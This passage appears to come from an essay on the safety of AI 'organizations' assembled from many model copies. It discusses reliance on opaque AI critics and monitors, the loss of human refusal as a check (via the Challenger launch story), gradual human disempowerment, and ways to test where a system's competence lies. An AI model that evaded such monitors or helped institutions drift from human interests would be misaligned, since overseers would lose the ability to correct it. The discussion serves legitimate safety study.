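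That argument is reasonable, but it is about containing members that people can't read, and it makes the system's safety depend heavily on the critics and monitors. People could do some of the checking themselves, but one of Drexler's supporters accepted in the comments that people could never check every instruction for a job such as surgery with nanoscale machines, and that other AI systems would have to. Those systems would also be opaque. Disagreement between them might still reveal a problem, but agreement would be reassuring only if they were unlikely to make the same mistake.

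### Members who refuse

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* counts it as an advantage that AI members would lack people's personal agendas and ambitions. But people also have a conscience, which sometimes leads them to refuse an order, warn an outsider or resign.

KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) describes how McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project, refused to sign the form approving the Challenger launch. His refusal didn't stop the launch, because another Thiokol manager, Joe Kilminster, sent NASA the company's written recommendation. Twelve days after the accident, a NASA official told the commission in a closed hearing that Thiokol had some concerns but approved the launch. McDonald, who was in the room, stood up and said that Thiokol had first recommended in writing against launching. The investigation then turned to the O-rings and the engineers' attempts to stop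 the launch. Thiokol demoted McDonald, but relented after a congressman threatened its NASA contracts, and put him in charge of redesigning the joints.

A refusal works best when the organization can't easily find someone else to do the job. On a carrier, any sailor on deck can stop the work, whereas Thiokol needed only one willing manager. An AI organization could replace a reluctant member with another copy in seconds, or change that member's instructions until it agreed.

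*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about society as a whole. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some influence over both. If AI takes over most of the work, institutions will have less need to keep people content. They could gradually stop serving human interests without any single AI system seizing power. For example, an agency that no longer needed human staff could carry out a policy that its former staff would have refused to implement.

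Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that he doubted this would happen if developers could align individual AI systems with their designers' intentions at little extra cost. People could then presumably ask their own AI systems to warn them and defend their interests. This is a fairly good answer for people who control such systems. It doesn't replace someone like McDonald, though, because a system that faithfully followed its designers' intentions would be unlikely to expose what they were doing.

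Developers can also train AI members to refuse harmful requests, and some already do. But copies of one model will tend to refuse and overlook the same things, unlike a group of people. Resistance from employees is also not always good, since they sometimes block useful changes to protect their own positions. An organization that removes this check would need to have a substitute in place, such as outsiders with the power to stop the work, before the last reluctant employee left.

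### Where does the competence lie?

The argument for assembled systems is strongest if their competence lies in a structure that people can read, because inspecting the structure then reveals most of what matters. In that case, an organization would have to keep most of its ability when weaker members filled its roles, and lose much of it when the members stayed the same but their roles and lines of communication were scrambled. People would also have to understand the plans and procedures that produce this ability, since a procedure that nobody can follow would leave the system opaque.

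Designers can test the first condition by swapping in weaker parts and measuring how much performance drops. Suppose they give the same tasks to a strong model and a weak one, testing each model both alone and in every role of an organization. The table shows two possible results as percentages of tasks completed.

| Model | Alone | In organization A | In organization B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 80 | 80 |
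| Weak | 20 | 75 | 30 |

Organizations A and B score equally well with strong members. Switching to weak members lowers A's score by only 5 points, and A's structure raises the weak model's score by 55, so most of A's competence is in its structure. The same switch lowers B's score by 50 points, so most of B's competence came from the strong model, which remains opaque however the designers arrange its copies.

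Designers would learn where a system's competence is concentrated by replacing one member at a time with a weaker one. If they could weaken every member except the coordinator with little loss in performance, most of the competence would be in the coordinator. They would also need to weaken several members at once, because one strong critic might compensate for a weakened one.

Nearly the whole crew of an aircraft carrier changes every 40 months or so, yet Rochlin and colleagues found that the ships kept working at a high level. So the competence doesn't depend on any particular sailor. But this doesn't show that less capable sailors could run the ships as well, because the newcomers are about as able as the people they replace, and experienced petty officers who move between similar ships help to train them. When the Navy cut one ship's training period by just two weeks, the risks to the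 crew and equipment visibly increased.

Among AI teams, MAKER came closest to passing the test. A fairly small model made every move in its puzzle correctly, but people had supplied the strategy. Using a smaller language model also still puts a general model in the role. A stricter test would use parts that can do only their own jobs and include tasks that the designers had not prepared for. On an ordinary day, people who could only read a scale or draw a line might navigate a ship as well as Hutchins's sailors did, so it would be more useful to compare them on the day the gyrocompass failed.
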